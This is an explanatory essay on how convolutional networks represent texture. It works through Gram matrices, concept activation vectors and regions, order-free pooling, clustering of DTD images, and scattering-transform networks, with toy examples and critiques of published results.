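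Suppose a layer has four positions in a row. Channel one responds to vertical lines and channel two to horizontal lines. One image is half plain and half covered by a grid of crossing lines. A second image has vertical lines in one half and horizontal lines in the other.

| | Channel one | Channel two | Averages | Gram matrix, row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing lines | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 2), (2, 2) |
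| Patchwork | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 0), (0, 2) |

The averages are identical, so a classifier that uses only averages or totals must give both images the same score. The Gram matrices differ in the entries that compare channel one with channel two.

Even if a linear classifier gives each position its own weight, as the usual CAV does, it can't separate the two textures when the pattern can start at any of the four positions and wrap around at the end. Averaged over the four starting points, both textures activate each channel by 0.5 at every position. A linear classifier's average score depends only on these average activations, so it is the same for both textures. The classifier therefore can't score every version of the first texture above zero and every version of the second below zero.

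One more layer can distinguish the crossing lines from the patchwork. A unit that adds the two channels, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero responds only where both lines are present. Its total is 2 for the crossing lines and 0 for the patchwork. A texture that exists only as a correlation in one layer can therefore be a direction in the next, so a CAV's failure in one layer doesn't rule out a direction in another layer.

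Gram matrices are also much larger than lists of averages, with 131,328 distinct entries for a layer of 512 channels, compared with 512 averages. *Inferring low-dimensional microstructure representations using convolutional neural networks* (2016), which uses the method on images of material structure, describes the information in Gram matrices as much richer.

The best-known evidence that correlations between channels matter comes from generating new textures. Gatys and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices, which record these correlations, matched those of a photograph. The result can look like another piece of the same material, with the details in new places. This suggests that the matrices preserve much of a texture's appearance, though it doesn't show that they group textures the way English words do.

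A channel with activations 1, 0, 1, 0 has the same Gram entry as one with 1, 1, 0, 0, so a Gram matrix can't distinguish even spacing from bunching unless another channel covers a large enough area to respond to the spacing. In *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018), images made by matching Gram matrices failed to reproduce long-range structure, while two methods that also matched longer-range correlations succeeded. Many of DTD's words, such as "chequered" and "honeycombed", describe regular spacing, so this limitation could matter for them.

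### Pooling without positions

The Gram matrix is one kind of *order-free pooling*, which combines the activations from all positions in a way that gives the same result if someone shuffles the positions. The simplest version is an average:

pooled vector = (1/n) Σₖ η(**f**ₖ)

The vector **f**ₖ contains every channel's activation at position k, and η is a function applied to each position separately. If η leaves **f**ₖ unchanged, averaging its output over the n positions gives the list of channel averages. If η multiplies the activations of every pair of channels, the same averaging gives the Gram matrix divided by n.

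Cimpoi and colleagues explain why averaging features across an image suits textures. Distant parts of a texture usually vary independently, so averaging over a large enough area removes details specific to one photograph and keeps the texture's statistics. If the camera moves slightly, every stripe on a shirt lands in a new position, but the pooled vector hardly changes. The same averaging would work badly for a face because it discards where the eyes are relative to the mouth.

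A *Fisher vector* keeps more detail than an average. To compute one, researchers first learn a set of typical activation patterns from data, then record how the activations near each pattern differ from it on average and how widely they spread. Cimpoi and colleagues used Fisher vectors and similar methods in place of a network's *fully connected* layers, the late layers in which every unit has a separate weight for every position. They report significantly higher accuracy in several areas of image recognition, without training the network further. On texture words, convolutional activations pooled in this way gave the best results at the time.

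The improvement doesn't come only from discarding positions. Cimpoi and colleagues suggest that leaving out the fully connected layers, which had learned to name ImageNet's objects, also makes the network easier to apply to other kinds of images. Pooling the same convolutional activations with and without their positions would test the effect of discarding positions more cleanly.

Pooling lets a researcher who knows the outline of a zebra in grass use only the positions inside that outline, without running the network again. The grass then doesn't dilute the stripes in the pooled result, even if the stripes cover a small part of the photograph.

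### Do the correlations group images by word?

If Gram matrices capture texture as people see it, images labelled with the same DTD word should have similar matrices. De Paolis and colleagues tested this on all of DTD's images, using 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, Inception V3, two versions of VGG, three of DenseNet and five of ResNet. They computed Gram matrices at five layers in each network, which were meant to be at comparable depths across networks.

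For each layer, they measured the Euclidean distance between every pair of matrices. They then clustered the matrices with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups. They stopped at 47 groups, the same as the number of words, and measured the mutual information between groups and words.

With 47 equally common words, the highest possible score is log₂ 47 ≈ 5.55 bits, and the best layer reached about 2.7 bits. The score generally rose with depth, and most networks scored highest in the last of the five layers. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that the Gram matrices don't recover the full class structure of DTD.

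#### What 2.7 bits means

With a score of about half the maximum, knowing an image's group still leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty about its texture word, about as much as choosing among seven equally likely words. The score doesn't mean that half the images are in the right group.

Accuracy could still be low or fairly high, because both are consistent with 2.7 bits. Suppose we name each group after its most common word. If every group contained an even mixture of about seven words, only 14% of the images would have the right name. If one word dominated each group and the other 46 were equally rare, about 65% would. Random groups should score close to zero bits, because de Paolis and colleagues corrected for the information that small samples produce by chance.

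Some of the missing information may not be recoverable from the images. DTD's words overlap, and each image counts under only one, so even people sorting the images might not reach 5.55 bits. But overlap probably doesn't explain all of the missing information. If the words fell into eleven equal families, like the eleven clusters in the 1997 lexicon, a network that separated the families perfectly but not the words within them would score log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

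#### Grouping and content

The clustering doesn't use the texture words, so it groups images by whatever differs most between their matrices, which could be contrast rather than texture. In the toy layer, the matrices for the crossing lines and the patchwork are 2.8 apart. If a higher-contrast photograph of the crossing lines doubled every activation, every entry in its matrix would rise from 2 to 8. Its matrix would then be 12 away from the original's, more than four times as far as the patchwork's. The clustering would group the patchwork with the original photograph of the crossing lines and leave the higher-contrast one on its own.

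A classifier trained with labels can learn to ignore contrast. In the 2016 test, classifiers using VGG's last convolutional layer chose the right DTD word for 69% of images. Fano's inequality allows a rough comparison with the clusters. An error rate of e leaves at most H(e) + e log₂ 46 bits of uncertainty about the word, where H(e) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. For e = 0.31, this is 2.6 bits, so the classifiers' answers shared at least 2.9 bits of information with the labels.

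That is already more than the best clustering, and the true figure is probably higher, because the classifiers' mistakes were unlikely to be spread evenly over the other 46 words. The classifiers used a different summary of the activations, so this doesn't show how much information the Gram matrices contain. Training a linear classifier on the same Gram matrices would test this more directly. The clustering result is good evidence that the matrices don't naturally form 47 groups matching the words when compared by plain distance, but only weak evidence that they lack the information needed to recover the words.

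#### Brain-like networks

De Paolis and colleagues also tested whether networks that better resemble biological vision group textures more like people do. They used Brain-Score, a collection of tests that measure how well a network predicts brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition. Across the 12 networks, none of seven Brain-Score measures correlated significantly with a network's best clustering score (correlations from −0.03 to −0.26, all p > 0.4).

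They conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that object-trained convolutional networks don't capture well. The data are too limited to support much of this conclusion. With 12 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, and the networks are not fully independent cases because they belong to only five families.

ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 also have oddly low scores on the test for V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual pathway. They score 0.06 and 0.01, while the other ten networks score between 0.35 and 0.40, so the correlation for V4 depends almost entirely on these two. All five layers from Inception V3 come from early in the network, which may have lowered its clustering score, since scores tended to rise with depth.

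#### Comparing transformers with people

In the odd-one-out experiment with "braided" textures, participants easily picked out the simplest synthetic textures, which consist of black and white squares. They found it harder to distinguish the original photographs from the output of the other two programs. De Paolis and colleagues then measured the extent to which images that were neighbours in one set stayed neighbours in another. In CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, the sets that people confused also had the most similar neighbourhoods. In VGG-19, neighbourhood similarity was not significantly related to people's accuracy.

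They suggest that models based only on local correlations may rest on too narrow a reading of Julesz. That is plausible, since attention can combine distant parts of an image. But each correlation with human accuracy used only six pairs of image sets, and VGG-19 was the only convolutional network. The three transformers also behaved alike, so they don't provide three independent confirmations.

The transformers matched people when the researchers averaged each layer's vectors over the image patches, without computing a Gram matrix. This fits the toy example, in which another layer turned a correlation into a response that remains after averaging. Attention may do something similar over longer distances.

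### A word spread over several clusters

Even when averages contain enough information, the examples of a word may not all lie in the same direction. Suppose a layer has one unit for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines, and both add up their responses over the whole image:

- vertical stripes: (4, 0)
- horizontal stripes: (0, 4)
- a plain surface: (0, 0)
- a grid: (4, 4)

The two striped images have the same average as the other two, (2, 2), so the difference of means is zero. No straight line separates the striped images from the other two, even though the layer's activations for all four are clearly different.

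Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) make the same point in *Concept Activation Regions* with an example about animals. A network can separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows with flat boundaries even if no flat boundary separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. They argue that ordinary training doesn't force a network to make concepts separable by a flat boundary, because the training doesn't use concept labels.

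They replace the direction with a *concept activation region*, the part of activation space in which examples of the concept are more common. They start with a measure of closeness between two activation vectors:

κ(**a**, **b**) = exp(−γ²‖**a** − **b**‖²)

This measure of closeness is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate that γ controls. The concept's density at a point is the point's average closeness to the positive images minus its average closeness to the negative ones.

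With γ = 0.5, an image at (4, 1), with strong vertical lines and faint horizontal ones, has an average closeness of 0.39 to the striped images and 0.06 to the others. Its density is the difference, 0.33, so it counts as striped. Computing the density is slow when there are many examples, so Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the actual boundary with an SVM that uses the same measure of closeness, which allows the boundary to curve.

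#### Regions against directions

Regions were tested on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative training examples per concept. They were clearly more accurate than linear classifiers in the main experiments, especially in later layers. In the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-50 trained on birds, however, they were only slightly more accurate, averaging 89% across the birds' visual attributes, compared with 87% for linear classifiers.

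The number of units may explain why the advantage varies. The digit network's last hidden layer has only five units to separate ten digits, while the ResNet-50 has 2,048 units for 200 species. If each species formed a tight cluster and the clusters' centres were not specially aligned, a flat boundary could separate any subset of the species from the rest. The problem with the four line patterns arises because four clusters share only two dimensions, so it should be less common in wide layers.

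The results on DTD are similar, since curved boundaries raised accuracy with VGG's activations by only about five points. Some words may therefore correspond to curved or divided regions, but linear boundaries achieve most of the accuracy that curved ones do. Crabbé and van der Schaar didn't test DTD's words.

#### A region can be a list of classes

A region flexible enough to include both vertical and horizontal stripes can also include unrelated things. A region that covers tigers and zebras will classify new photographs of both animals as striped, even if the network represents only the two species and nothing they share. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that go unambiguously with particular classes, so their test can't distinguish a representation of "striped back" from a list of species with striped backs. Linear classifiers in wide layers have the same weakness. It would help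 to test the region on species left out of its training, or on striped shirts.

Regions also need a replacement for the TCAV score, since they have no single direction to step along. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the TCAR score, which is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. For birds, TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the true share of images showing each attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. TCAV sometimes linked a class to an attribute it doesn't have, such as yellow wings for American crows.

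This comparison favours the new score, TCAR, because it and TCAV measure different things. TCAR estimates how often a concept is present, while TCAV is meant to measure whether more of the concept would raise the class score. If every zebra photograph shows stripes but the network recognises zebras by their manes, a TCAR score of 1 and a TCAV score near 0.5 could both be correct.

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose measuring a concept's influence at each point by using the direction in which the concept's density rises fastest as a local CAV. Near (4, 1), this direction points mostly towards fewer horizontal lines, while near (1, 4) it points towards fewer vertical ones. Moving in either direction makes the image more clearly striped, but changes different units.

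### A network that starts from texture statistics

Gatys and colleagues looked for texture statistics in a network trained to recognize objects. Zhang and colleagues instead built a network that computes known texture statistics before any training. They assume that an average over one large image is close to the average over all images generated by the same process, which is reasonable for gravel but less so for a photograph with one large spiral.

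Their statistics come from the *scattering transform*, which uses wavelets, small wave-shaped filters that respond to ripples of a particular width and orientation:

1. Filter the image with wavelets of several widths and orientations.
2. Keep the size of each response and discard its phase, so that a ripple counts the same wherever its light and dark parts fall.
3. Filter the resulting maps with wider wavelets and again keep only the sizes.
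4. Average the maps from both rounds over a large area.

For an image x and two wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂, the second round gives

average of | |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ |

where ⋆ means filtering. On pinstriped cloth, the first round measures how much fine vertical striping there is. The second measures how that striping varies over longer distances, for example whether the stripes come in groups.

Zhang and colleagues wrote these steps as a convolutional network whose starting weights reproduce the transform exactly. Extra connections between channels start at zero. They first train only a linear classifier on top, then the whole network, with an optional penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, meant to keep the filters understandable. They also prove a bound on the gap between training and test error. The bound grows with the distance the weights are allowed to move.

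#### Results on four datasets

They trained on DTD, satellite images (EuroSAT), photographs of materials (MINC-2500) and a large texture collection (SuroTex). The table gives test accuracy after training on the full training sets. The last column shows results for an earlier design that keeps the wavelets fixed and learns how to combine their outputs.

| | Fixed statistics | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, strong penalty | Same design, random start | Fixed wavelets, learned combinations |
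|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 35.4% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 34.1% | 21.9% |
| EuroSAT | 87.1% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| MINC-2500 | 40.6% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 69.6% |
| SuroTex | 94.6% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

On DTD, the fixed statistics do slightly better than the same network trained from random weights, and fine-tuning adds about eight points. The fine-tuned network's relative advantage over the randomly started one is larger when there is less training data. With a tenth of the training images, about six per word, the fine-tuned network reached 19.3% and the randomly started one 11.1%.

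Guessing would be right about 2% of the time, so the statistics do carry information about the words. But the 43.3% accuracy is close to the 44.0% that Cimpoi and colleagues got from the best hand-designed texture filters in 2016, and far below the 64.1% from linear classifiers on VGG. VGG had the advantage of training on ImageNet, whereas the new network learned only from DTD's training images, about 64 per word. Objects in DTD's photographs, such as cobwebs and waffles, may also help VGG more than they help a network built for repeating patterns.

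The filters remained recognisable after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues matched each filter to the most similar wavelet in the original family. Filters in the fine-tuned network stayed closer to this family than those in the randomly initialised network, even when both had moved equally far. The fine-tuned filters' widths and orientations hardly changed with the strong penalty, but changed substantially on DTD without it, so the most accurate version is also harder to interpret.

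#### Where "striped" would be

Each channel in the starting network has a clear meaning, such as "fine vertical ripples that vary over a medium distance", but none means "striped". The starting weights don't depend on the labels. Relabelling the images by manufacturer instead of texture would change only the final classifier in the fixed version, which would still compute the same statistics.

DTD's labels first affect the network through that classifier, which learns one set of weights for "striped". These weights form a direction in the space of statistics, much like a CAV. Fine-tuning can then adjust the earlier filters to suit the words, but a strong penalty limits how much they change. The network therefore mainly represents statistics that help to separate the named textures, and its only clear counterpart to a word is a direction learned from the labels.

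The theory behind the network requires only that different classes have separate sets of statistics, not that each class has its own direction, so "striped" could cover one cluster for vertical stripes and another for horizontal ones. The linear classifier is more restrictive. With only the first round of filtering, it couldn't accept both kinds of stripes while rejecting plain surfaces and grids, as in the two-unit example. The second round of filtering, or mixing between channels during fine-tuning, might solve this.

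Rotating DTD's striped photographs by 90 degrees would test whether a network represents stripes independently of their orientation. People would still call the photographs striped, but the vertical and horizontal statistics would swap. If the "striped" score stayed high, while grids and plain surfaces still scored low, the network would have combined the separate orientations into something closer to what the word means.
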